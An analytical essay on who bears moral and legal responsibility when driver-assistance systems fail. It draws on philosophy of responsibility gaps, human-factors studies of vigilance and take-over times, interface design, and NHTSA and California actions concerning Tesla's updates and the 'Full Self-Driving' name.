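In a hypothetical case, a car with a driver assistance system is travelling on a motorway at sunset. The low sun dazzles its camera, the system fails to detect a road crew's trailer standing in the lane, and the collision kills a worker. The driver supervising the system, the engineer in charge of testing the camera software, and the regulator who allowed the car to be sold all had a part in this. Whether any of them is responsible depends on further facts.

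| | No one is responsible | Several people are partly responsible | Someone is responsible but cannot be identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Was watching, but a lorry hid the trailer until it was too late to brake | Was reading a message | Was watching, but a lorry hid the trailer |
| Engineer | Tested carefully in low sun and never saw the fault | Saw two similar failures and ignored them | Someone on the engineer's team deleted a failed test, and no record shows who |
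| Regulator | Reviewed the tests properly | Left a complaint about glare unread for months | Reviewed the tests that the company submitted |

In the left-hand column, the driver was unable to prevent the crash, and the engineer and regulator were ignorant through no fault of their own. If no one else was involved, no one is to blame, but there are usually others. A manager may have cut the testing short to meet a launch date, or the road crew's employer may have failed to put out warning signs. An apparent gap in responsibility may just mean that the investigator stopped looking too early.

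Control is divided in the same way in the middle column, but there is no gap because nobody has an excuse. Some philosophers would still see a gap here. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be attributed under leading theories and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* gives the example of a ship that sinks on an approved though riskier route after routine but sloppy maintenance. People are at fault, but their faults together don't seem to amount to full responsibility for the deaths.

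I wouldn't expect blame to add up to the size of the harm, even for one person, though the intuition that it should is real. A driver who reads a message for three seconds and kills somebody is no more careless than one who reads for just as long and gets home safely. Small faults in traffic often cause terrible harm, even when no complicated organisation is involved.

In the right-hand column, someone clearly did wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann compare this situation to stepping in chewing gum on the pavement, where whoever dropped it deserves a telling-off but is long gone. The problem is that no one knows who did it, and better records would solve that. For example, the company could log every change to a test with the name of the person who made it. The log would not help in the left-hand column, where there is no culprit.

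In real cases, responsibility may be hard to assign because people rely on each other. The driver assumes that the engineer has made the car safe in low sun. The engineer assumes that the driver will catch whatever the camera misses, and the regulator assumes that the company has checked both. Relying on someone else is a good excuse only if it was reasonable. An engineer who had seen data showing that drivers stop watching the road could not reasonably rely on them. If managers kept that data from the engineer, the engineer may be excused and the managers blamed instead.

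### Blame and liability

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a party can bear either one without the other. Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong without an excuse. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face some other penalty, and the law can impose it on a party that did nothing wrong. In the version of the crash where no one was to blame, a no-fault scheme could still compensate the dead worker's family, but the payment would not close the gap in culpability.

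An engineer may ignore a dangerous fault for years and, by luck, nobody gets hurt. The engineer still deserves blame, but nobody has an injury to claim damages for. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, write that the moral and legal sides of most responsibility gaps often overlap but never fully coincide.

Ordinary people seem to make the distinction too. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

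Compensation is an easier problem than fault, because a legislature can decide who pays without settling who was to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that new liability rules may be needed but warn against relying on them alone. A rich company can afford to pay damages and carry on as before, and a lot of careless behaviour will never be proved to the standard courts require.

### Replacing the idea of a gap

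Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the notion of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They criticise a definition under which a gap exists when an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can only be a reason to do something if it is possible. It must therefore be possible to attribute the blame, which contradicts the definition.

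This argument succeeds against that definition if reasons imply abilities. It doesn't refute Da Silva's version, in which strong intuitions only suggest that someone should bear more responsibility, since people can have that intuition even if it is wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain the intuition by saying that we picture a human adult doing what the machine did and feel that the same amount of blame must belong somewhere. A young child would be a fairer comparison, since a child can also act without being morally responsible, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

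They prefer to talk about *control gaps*. An agent has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it should have or, in a machine's case, should imitate. They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, but a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes may not have. A car that can't cope with low sun has a control gap if it endangers people more than is morally acceptable, whether or not it has hit anyone. Its designers, manufacturer and regulators have a duty to close the gap.

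Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, as with the deleted test in the invented crash. A *control misalignment* is a problem with how control is distributed. The crash would involve one if the engineer had known about the glare but had no authority to delay the launch, while the driver, who could have switched the system off, had never heard of the problem.

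Looking for misaligned control is a better way to prevent crashes than looking for a culprit, because a company can do it before anyone gets hurt. Finding a culprit after a crash does not correct the misalignment. If a court convicted the driver for reading a message, for example, the next engineer would still have no authority to delay a launch.

The new vocabulary has problems, though. Calling control misaligned presupposes a view of who ought to have it, and people will disagree about that just as they disagree about whose reasons a car should track. The vocabulary also does not obviously address the concerns of the worker's family in the version where everyone took proper care and the worker died anyway. The family may still want somebody to answer for the death, and hearing that the concept behind their complaint was defective would give them little comfort.

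### Why some philosophers are not worried

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps in culpability exist but deny that AI has introduced anything new. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of this view, society has to reduce the total risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to each person involved. If designers meet both aims and set the tolerated failure rate as low as is technologically feasible, a death for which nobody is culpable is sad but not a moral problem.

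Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas nobody has yet settled what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on several companies and its users. They also distrust "technologically feasible" as a standard because it encourages engineers to decide how much risk the public should bear. Courts used to let doctors largely set the standard of care in medicine, but have been moving away from that because professional opinion can be too conservative or self-interested. The bridge comparison therefore works best for a mature technology with public standards, which automated driving is only beginning to have.

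Daniel Tigard is more sceptical. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, he holds that no gap remains once we clarify our concepts. This may be right about some cases, such as the one in which an engineer on the team deleted a test. But clearer concepts don't always remove gaps. When Santoni de Sio and Mecacci clarified the concept of responsibility, they identified four gaps instead of one.

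In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs challenges the pessimists to explain when responsibility gaps occur and why they matter. A complete gap requires every contributor to have an excuse, which partly answers the first question and suggests that complete gaps are rarer than Matthias feared. The usual answer to the second is that gaps weaken the incentive to be careful and leave victims without redress. Liability can provide some of that incentive and redress, so the case for worrying is strongest where the law doesn't apply, as with the engineer who ignores a fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

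John Danaher has argued that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Making a tragic choice, where every option wrongs somebody, is a heavy burden. Letting a machine choose may spare people that burden, but only if we accept that nobody then carries the full responsibility. His argument is reasonable for a car that must hit one of two people, but it has little bearing on a car that fails to see a trailer. No one faced a tragic choice there, so there is no such burden to spare the people who might have tested the camera more thoroughly.

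Sven Nyholm describes automated driving as a collaboration in which humans are the senior partners, because they set the goals, supervise the car and can stop or change it. He therefore holds them responsible, rather than treating the car as an independent agent whose actions need an owner. This usefully corrects Matthias, who pays little attention to the people who keep maintaining and updating a machine after its sale. But it leaves open which humans are responsible, since the driver may be the only one who can stop the car in time, while only the company understands how it works.

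There is also a risk of blaming the wrong person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that when a person and an AI working together cause harm, observers shift responsibility onto the person because they see the AI as having less autonomy. In a car that person is usually the driver, who can become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little power to control. Nyholm's view is fair to the driver only if they were actually able to supervise the system, which a job description can't establish.

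## What drivers can do and what interfaces ask of them

Decades before cars could steer themselves, psychologists were studying the abilities a driver needs to supervise such a car or take it over in time.

### Skill, vigilance and the ironies of automation

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described three ways in which people carry out a task. *Skill-based* behaviour takes little conscious thought, like the small steering corrections that keep a car in its lane. *Rule-based* behaviour applies a learned rule to a familiar situation, such as braking when the light turns amber and there is room to stop. People fall back on *knowledge-based* behaviour when no rule fits. A driver who comes round a bend at night and finds a fallen tree across the road has to work out what has happened and what to do, which is slow and prone to error. Unlike Michon's levels, which sort the tasks of driving,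 Rasmussen's sort the ways a person performs them. Changing gear, for example, is rule-based for a learner and skill-based for an experienced driver.

Norman Mackworth studied a different ability, *vigilance*, the capacity to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In experiments published in 1948 and prompted by the work of wartime radar operators, volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours. Now and then the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they noticed. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more of these double jumps.

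Supervising a car that rarely errs is a similar job. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, explain that a driver who has nothing to do but monitor loses *situation awareness*, her grasp of what is around the car and what it is likely to do next. She reacts more slowly, and her reactions may not suit the situation. Her inattention is a result of how human cognition works, not simply a choice. Operators who supervise automatic positioning systems on ships have the same problem, and described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", according to Calvert and colleagues in their 2023 work on traffic design.

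Lisanne Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983) was about industrial plants, but it applies well to cars. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator gets out of practice, yet has to step in when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Improving the automation adds to this problem, because the operator practises even less.

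Airline pilots, who also have to take over when automation fails, rehearse rare failures in simulators throughout their careers. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Alexander Eriksson's thesis, examines two accidents in which trained crews still failed to recover the aircraft after the automation could no longer handle the situation. Eriksson blames poor or missing feedback from the automated systems. Car buyers can start using comparable features without any extra training.

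### Matching tasks to abilities

*Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) combines Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour with SAE International's levels of automation. For each level, it counts the tasks the driver still has to do, the tasks the system has taken over, and the new tasks that automation introduces. As the level rises, demand for skill-based and rule-based behaviour falls. But the new tasks call for behaviour that drivers have never learned, as Research Outreach (2020) explains in a profile of Heikoop's work. For example, driving lessons don't teach people how to judge whether software has detected a cyclist.

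Heikoop and colleagues found the critical gap between what the task demands and what people can supply around Level 3, where the user gets no practice but is still the fallback. For example, a commuter may be answering messages in a motorway jam when a take-over request comes. She first has to work out what prompted the request, which is knowledge-based work. She then needs the right rule for the traffic around her and the steering skill to carry it out. At Level 2 she would, in theory, already have been watching the road, and at Level 4 the car would have dealt with the problem itself.

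Counting tasks doesn't measure how hard they are, however, and other evidence suggests that Level 2 may be as dangerous as Level 3. In test-track experiments, drivers whose car prompted them before a hazard became visible took over safely. They drove about as well as they did after a long period of manual driving, at least when the automation had been on for less than 15 minutes. Drivers of assisted cars, who got no prompt, did not reliably respond. A Level 3 user has more to recover than a Level 2 driver, but usually gets a signal to start.

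### Take-over times

Recovery time is easier to measure. Most early experiments put drivers in emergencies, with a take-over request coming on average about six seconds before a hazard. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent take-overs, such as when a car approaches its motorway exit.

Researchers put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator made from a Jaguar and had them travel at 70 mph on a three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. In one automated drive the participants watched the system, and in another they read *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds a symbol and a recorded voice told them to resume control or hand it back to the car, which they did by pressing a button on a tablet. They were told to comply only when they felt it was safe. Each drive left time for about 12 take-overs.

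Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, then repeated the watching condition with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. The table gives the results of both studies and how far a car would travel in each time at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second).

| Condition | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, watching the system | 2.0 s (55 m) | 4.6 s (127 m) | 25.8 s (715 m) |
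| Simulator, reading | 3.2 s (88 m) | 6.1 s (168 m) | 21.0 s (583 m) |
| Motorway, watching the system | 1.2 s (34 m) | 3.1 s (86 m) | 15.4 s (428 m) |

Researchers usually round the range of take-over times in the simulator to 2 to 26 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 56 to 722 metres. Most take-overs were much closer to the fast end. In the watching condition, the middle half of the times lay within 1.6 seconds of one another, but some were much slower.

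An average take-over time does not show how long the slowest take-overs last. If a designer allowed only the median time, half of all take-overs would be unfinished when the system disengaged. Eriksson and Stanton recommend designing for the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as designers of seats and controls do for body size. That is much better, but one take-over in twenty would still exceed the upper limit, or 5,000 a day if a country's drivers made 100,000 take-overs daily.

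The driver who took 26 seconds to take over was in no hurry and had permission to wait, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone needed that long. Reading slowed take-overs by about 1.5 seconds at the median, but this driver was in the watching condition. The driver may have been daydreaming, waiting for a gap in traffic or looking for the button.

Drivers can take over faster under pressure, but they may do it badly. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a lead time of around seven seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Such reactions may be acceptable to avoid a crash, but they would be a poor way to handle a routine handover, such as when leaving a motorway.

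The times on the real motorway were shorter, perhaps because the risk was real, the Tesla had a stalk instead of a touchscreen button, and its drivers had experience with assistance systems. Eriksson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times and conclude that simulators are valid for this research. But they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The correlation is evidence that the two distributions have a similar shape, including the long tail, but not that a person who is slow in the simulator will also be slow on the road.

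A driver who has just taken the wheel still has to do something useful with it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and divided the *time budget*, the time between the request and the system's limit, into two parts:

time budget = take-over time + buffer

Across the studies compared, the recommended time budgets left a mean buffer of 6 seconds on top of a mean take-over time of 2.65 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 240 metres in that combined time. Researchers have often used a budget of seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers understand the traffic around them poorly with so little time. If a very long budget means the request comes well before any visible reason for it, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

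### The interface, step by step

Designers use displays, sensors, sounds and, as a last resort, the brakes to try to close the gap between a driver's abilities and her duties. Each of these measures requires them to assume something about her.

A **mode display** is a symbol or coloured light that shows which feature is on. It helps a driver who looks at it, knows what it means and remembers what the mode requires of her. If she fails to do any of these, she can develop *mode confusion*, a mistaken belief about which driving mode is active and so about who is driving, even when the display is correct. In the Tesla that Eriksson and colleagues used, braking switched off both automatic steering and speed control, but turning the wheel switched off only the steering. A driver who steered around some debris might think she had full control again while the car was still holding its speed. The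 commuter could make a worse mistake by answering messages with only her Level 2 feature on, especially if its name suggests that the car drives itself.

Drivers can also miss the moment when a mode ends. In one experiment that *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* reviews, the automation switched off without an advance request to take over, and drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. Eriksson suggests making similar modes look more different and showing drivers what the sensors have detected. Another experiment provides some support for this kind of feedback, as drivers who could see the automation's reliability responded to a failure 1.1 seconds sooner on average.

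**Attention monitoring.** Sensors in the steering wheel can detect the driver's hands, and a camera can follow the driver's eyes. Designers have to assume that a person who is holding the wheel and facing forward is also following the traffic. On a test track, however, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel neither made them steer earlier in an emergency nor prevented crashes. A camera check is harder to pass, but it can only establish where the driver is looking. A driver may look straight at a stationary lorry and expect the car to brake for it.

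Liang and colleagues rate physical readiness and gaze as well-tested predictors of take-over time. Heart rate and similar signals might reveal more about a driver's mental state, but they are noisy and depend heavily on the situation. Existing monitors are therefore better at estimating how soon a driver will act than at detecting whether she knows what to do.

Take-over warnings get stronger if the driver doesn't respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* studied how people perform just after waking, using a simulator whose seat reclined to 45 degrees during automated driving. At a take-over request, the seat moved upright, a red steering wheel appeared on the display, and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five.

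This sequence suits a driver who hasn't noticed the first signal. A driver who has noticed it but is groggy or confused needs an explanation, and extra noise may make her worse. Liang and colleagues point out that high arousal can counteract sleepiness for a while, but too much can lead to overreaction. Calvert and colleagues report that when something deviated from normal on ships, so many alarms went off at once that operators struggled to see what was wrong.

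A **take-over request** gives the driver a deadline for taking control, which varies with the reason for the request. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* describes a simulated interface that gave drivers 45 seconds and a mild signal before the end of an automated stretch of road, but 8 seconds and a harsher alarm after an unexpected event such as the loss of sensors. The ten-second transition in UN Regulation 157 lies between the two.

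A driver whose hands are on the wheel may still not be ready to take over fully. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* cites earlier findings that drivers can steady a car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but that tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes, benefit from a longer handover. A driver may therefore be steering steadily in a lane that is about to close. A takeover request also depends on the system detecting its own limit. An undetected failure to spot a motorcyclist, for example, won't trigger a request.

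If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, a Level 3 car may perform a fallback manoeuvre, braking to a standstill. Its designers have to assume the driver will stay unresponsive, but she may wake up partway through and grab the wheel while the car is slowing down in fast traffic. The drivers behind also have to notice that a car is stopping for no visible reason.

A good fallback does more than any alarm to reduce the danger when a driver is slow to take over. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about 14 seconds and 193 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If the system can still detect the road and steer over that distance, a driver who takes 26 seconds to respond will be in a stationary car. That is dangerous on a motorway, but much less so than a moving car with nobody driving. The fallback doesn't protect her if the sensors have failed or the system never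 detected the hazard.

### What users and examiners say

People who drive with these systems every day don't necessarily feel the mismatch. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with people testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, using the 99 of 103 interviews that were good enough. A program searched the transcripts for words such as "brake" close to words such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged by hand whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which was their measure of tracking.

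Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping lane gives these totals:

| The driver described | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting the system | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But the car had also failed to do what they wanted in 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe, nearly a quarter.

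Some of these drivers had good reasons for feeling safe, because they knew about a weakness in the car and had found a way to deal with it. One kept a foot over the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Others assumed the software was right when they were unsure. One driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but proved to be faster ten seconds later. The lane change may have been a clever decision, but a driver who learns to trust the car's decisions over their own will be slow to intervene when the car makes a mistake.

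The totals count remarks rather than journeys, so they can't show how often drivers were disappointed with the car. Suryana and colleagues also drew on volunteers recruited through social media, who were probably keener on the technology than most. And "comfort" was a search term for both safety and trust, so the two sets of results may overlap.

Driving examiners are more worried. In a focus group reported by Heikoop and colleagues in 2020, 11 Dutch examiners thought that driver assistance systems were being brought to market improperly, because nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that buyers understood what their cars could do. They also considered it a serious problem that automation surprises drivers.

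The examiners disagreed about the remedy. Some doubted that drivers could learn these tasks and thought that responsibility shouldn't lie with the driver at this stage. Others preferred learning through experience, which leaves open who is responsible while the driver is still inexperienced. As a group, they wanted systems that were intuitive, easy and even fun to use, and they did not want monitoring to be a key part of driving or driver training. They argued that monitoring well takes extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has. Eleven examiners are too few to represent the profession, but their views are relevant because their job is to judge whether people are fit to drive.

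### Sharing the wheel or trading it

Designers could also give the driver more to do. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compares haptic control, in which the driver and the automation steer together, with traded control. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force, and gradually took over again after she had relaxed her grip for a second.

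The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community in Delft. They wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals. After one manual drive, each participant completed eight automated drives, four with each version. In every automated drive, the system silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the participant could prevent a collision. The researchers recorded reaction times, steering forces and how close the car came to a crash. After each drive, participants rated statements about control, understanding, cooperation, responsibility, safety and trust from 1 to 10.

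With haptic control, participants reacted faster, used less peak force and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often. Four other measures, including driving smoothness, showed no clear difference. Participants tended to rate haptic control higher for feeling they had enough control, understanding the car and working with it, although the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

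Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. In the haptic version, a reaction began when the driver's force first conflicted with the automation's, while in the traded version it began when control was transferred. The difference in safety margin is more convincing because the researchers defined the margin the same way for both versions. The traded version also lacked the audible warnings and take-over requests that a commercial product might have, so the study did not compare the best designs of each type.

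The ratings were a poor guide to what drivers did. The researchers had predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings and confirmed one. Participants who fought the steering less were more likely to feel that the car understood them, although it was only following a recorded path. Contrary to another prediction, people who reacted later to the failure felt more in control. A manufacturer could therefore tune a steering wheel to make drivers feel understood and in control without making them any better at avoiding a motorcyclist.

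Participants felt responsible under both versions, apparently because the researchers had told them that they were. Feeling responsible meets only half of the tracing condition.

Haptic control looks promising as a way to keep drivers involved, but the experiment hardly tested vigilance. The participants knew the system might fail, and it failed in every automated drive, each under two minutes long. A driver whose car has already handled 999 stop signs correctly has good reason to no longer expect a failure.

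### Better monitoring and more training

A manufacturer might accept all of this but argue that the mismatch is temporary, because cameras will get better at detecting distraction, cars will adjust their warnings to each driver, and drivers will learn the new tasks as they once learned to use mirrors.

Adjusting the warning is the most promising part of this reply. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's take-over time and add a buffer. A driver who is reading might get 12 seconds' warning, 6 to take over and 6 as a buffer, which is 333 metres at 100 km/h. This is easy at a motorway exit, because the map shows the exit kilometres ahead, and Eriksson argues that the same is often true of roadworks. But if the sensors first detect a stopped vehicle at 150 metres, the driver has 5.4 seconds instead of 12, however accurately the car predicted her take-over time.

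Training works best on things a person can know. A short lesson could teach buyers that the speed control stays on when they turn the wheel, or that the software relies on lane lines. It would also help with tracing. The examiners complain that nobody takes charge of this training, which is a reason to assign the job to someone, and doing so wouldn't be expensive.

Training does less for sustained attention. Mackworth's volunteers knew what to look for and still missed it. A lesson can warn drivers that their minds will wander, but it can't stop that from happening an hour into a quiet motorway journey. More frequent alerts may bring drivers' eyes back to the road, but would leave them mainly responding to alerts. By Bainbridge's argument, drivers also need more training as the system improves, because they get less practice and face stranger situations when they do have to act. Airlines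 pay for regular simulator sessions for that reason, but few car owners would pay for them.

The reply is strongest for Level 3 systems that can predict their own limits, warn early and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. It is weak for Level 2 systems, which most people have and which fail without a signal. Calvert and colleagues concluded in 2020 that drivers are often expected to perform tasks they can't reasonably be expected to perform. A better camera could establish more reliably that a driver was failing at such a task, but unless the car can then slow down or drive without her, the camera will mostly provide better evidence against her after a crash.

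## How manufacturers manage, market and change their systems

Long before a driver gets into the car, the manufacturer has determined much of what she can do in an emergency. It chooses where she can switch the system on, how closely the car monitors her attention, what the car records, and what name to sell the system under.

The roads a system is used on determine which errors the driver has to catch. A driver using Ford's or General Motors' hands-free feature on a motorway never has to catch a missed red light, but one using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in a city does.

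Attention monitoring affects how ready a driver is to take over. If a car lets her look away for five seconds before it sounds an alert, it travels 139 metres in that time at 100 km/h. A shorter limit would keep her eyes on the road, but it would annoy customers who bought the feature to relax.

Recording a fault can't help the driver when it happens, but without a record, engineers may not learn of the fault before another driver encounters it. The system's name affects what the driver thinks her job is. If she believes the car drives itself, she has little reason to watch it.

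NHTSA is now questioning Tesla about these choices. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, defect investigators asked three things a company would normally want to know before launch: where drivers may put their hands, what else they may do while the system is on, and which kinds of misuse the designers had considered.

### Safety management and the safety case

A *safety management system* is the set of procedures a company uses to find, assess and reduce risks over a product's life. Engineers list what could go wrong and estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is. They change the design, or restrict where the vehicle can drive itself, until they consider the remaining risk acceptable. After launch, staff collect complaints and crash data and report anything that contradicts the estimates. These procedures depend on someone having the authority to stop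 a release.

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, place this work in a layer of "management and operations" between technical design and regulation. The people in this layer coordinate work across the supply chain and look after intellectual property and liability. A manager may therefore have to decide whether to tell a supplier about a camera's weakness while worrying that the message will be used in a lawsuit.

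The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty components, such as a sensor that stops working. Another, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, because a sensor has limits (low sun can dazzle a camera) or people misuse the product in foreseeable ways. Under ISO 21448, engineers are supposed to find as many of these *triggering conditions* as they can, deal with them, and then argue that the ones they haven't found are unlikely to cause harm.

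That argument belongs in the safety case, the company's reasoned evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In an invented example, a company claims that drivers get enough warning when the sun blinds the camera. The claim depends on four steps:

1. The software detects that the camera is blinded. The evidence is a set of tests at many sun angles.
2. The warning comes early enough for a driver to take over. The evidence is track measurements and take-over times.
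3. Drivers notice the warning and know what to do. The evidence is a trial with ordinary customers.
4. No later change has made these tests out of date. The evidence is a log of software updates.

A claim fails if any step in the argument for it fails. Burton and McDermid use the term *assurance uncertainty* for doubts about the evidence, the reasoning, or whether the argument still holds as the system and its surroundings change.

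Commercial pressure can influence how much risk a company decides is acceptable. According to Burton and McDermid, ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit, so a manager with a launch date to meet has some room to choose a lenient one.

It can also affect how sensitive a warning is. Suppose the sun blinds the camera on 100 of every 100,000 trips. A sensitive detector catches 95 of these but also gives false alarms on about 2,000 (2%) of the other trips. Customers complain, and engineers make the detector less sensitive. False alarms drop to about 200, but the detector now catches only 70 of the dangerous trips. Most customers would call this an improvement, although 25 more drivers get no warning.

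NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and of any loss in real detections. The request isn't evidence that Tesla struck a bad balance, since every company that sells a warning system faces this trade-off.

### Updating the car and updating the driver

Cars and their drivers now change after the sale. Calvert and colleagues show how in their *operational process design*, a diagram of who influences an automated vehicle. Designers try to build human reasons into the software, and many of those reasons come from society and government. Designers and the public then learn what goes well or badly when the vehicle is on the road in traffic, and they may demand or make changes.

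In *explicit distal updating*, someone outside the vehicle deliberately changes the car or its driver, for instance with a software release or a training course. *Implicit proximal updating* is learning on the road. A driver whose car nearly hits the one in front may keep a larger gap from then on, and some software may learn similarly.

Calvert and colleagues apply the scheme to three real cases, the first of which concerns video games. At the end of 2020, Tesla began to allow games on the central screen of a moving car. It said that only passengers should play, but nothing stopped the driver from playing. NHTSA opened an investigation into more than half a million cars in late 2021, and within a week Tesla locked the games while the car was moving. In the same year, Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and internet programmes during driving, reported itself to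 NHTSA and recalled the cars. Both companies made an explicit distal update, but neither update removed the boredom that makes games tempting. Mercedes-Benz acted on its own information, while Tesla acted after press coverage and pressure from the regulator.

The case for driver training rests on an experiment that Shaw and colleagues published in 2020. Drivers given only an operating manual took almost ten times as long to turn their full attention to the road when needed as drivers given specific training. Calvert and colleagues suggest a short course and a mock exam for buyers. They also describe a General Motors patent application for a system that would coach a learner during a drive while the software learned what that person could do.

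The last case Calvert and colleagues discuss is the self-learning vehicle. Developers usually give each part of the software a narrow technical goal, such as detecting objects with a certain accuracy. A detector can meet its goal in training and still misread a lorry crossing the road. Calvert and colleagues want designers to account for human reasons throughout the chain of software and to build in a check against a basic set of those reasons.

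The scheme is too optimistic about learning on the road. Calvert and colleagues suggest that a driver who has a near miss while playing a game may then understand the car and her own role better. That is plausible, but most trips in a reliable car involve no near miss. From those trips she learns that nothing goes wrong when she stops watching, so implicit updating can reduce control as easily as increase it.

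### After an overnight update

Much of what a driver knows about her car applies to only one version of its software. She may have learned that it brakes too late for the stop sign near her home. An update could fix that, and her extra caution there would do no harm. But if the same update made the car brake late at another junction, she would not know until she got there.

Programmers call it a *regression* when a change breaks something that used to work. NHTSA found that Tesla often used "regressions" as a measure of performance in its internal documents, and asked the company to define the term and explain how it uses regressions in testing.

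Updates can change the warnings too. In 2024 Tesla turned its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds unnecessarily. But a driver who had relied on the chime would now have to notice a yellow message, perhaps while driving in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla what studies or tests it did on drivers' ability to recognise when they need to intervene.

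After an update, the driver still knows that she must supervise, but her knowledge of what the car can do may be out of date, so she may no longer meet the tracing condition. Engineers may have current knowledge, but they can't brake for her. Release notes help if she reads them, understands them and still remembers them when she drives into fog weeks later. Requiring a short demonstration before she can switch the changed feature back on would be more reliable and, in Calvert and colleagues' terms, would update the driver along with the car.

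Officials can also lack information about a manufacturer's changes. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's remedy for glare in March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the remedy or which cars had it.

### The dispute over the name

California has challenged the names Tesla gives its systems. According to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, an administrative judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Full Self-Driving" was plainly false. The judge found "Autopilot" less directly false, but said it was part of a pattern of vague wording meant to mislead consumers. Tesla argued that there was no evidence that any customer had been harmed, and the judge answered that the state may police advertising without such evidence.

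A judge ordered a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California, delayed for 90 days so that the company could make changes. In February 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped the suspension because Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla responded publicly that no customer had come forward with a problem.

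That reply is a weak argument about control, because a driver who overestimates her car has no reason to complain until it fails. However, the ruling did not establish, or need to establish, that the names had caused any crash.

On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Tesla had argued this in its appeal, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The court did not decide whether the statement was true. Buyers can still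 sue individually, but the sums at stake are small for a lawsuit. One plaintiff had paid $8,000 for the software in 2017.

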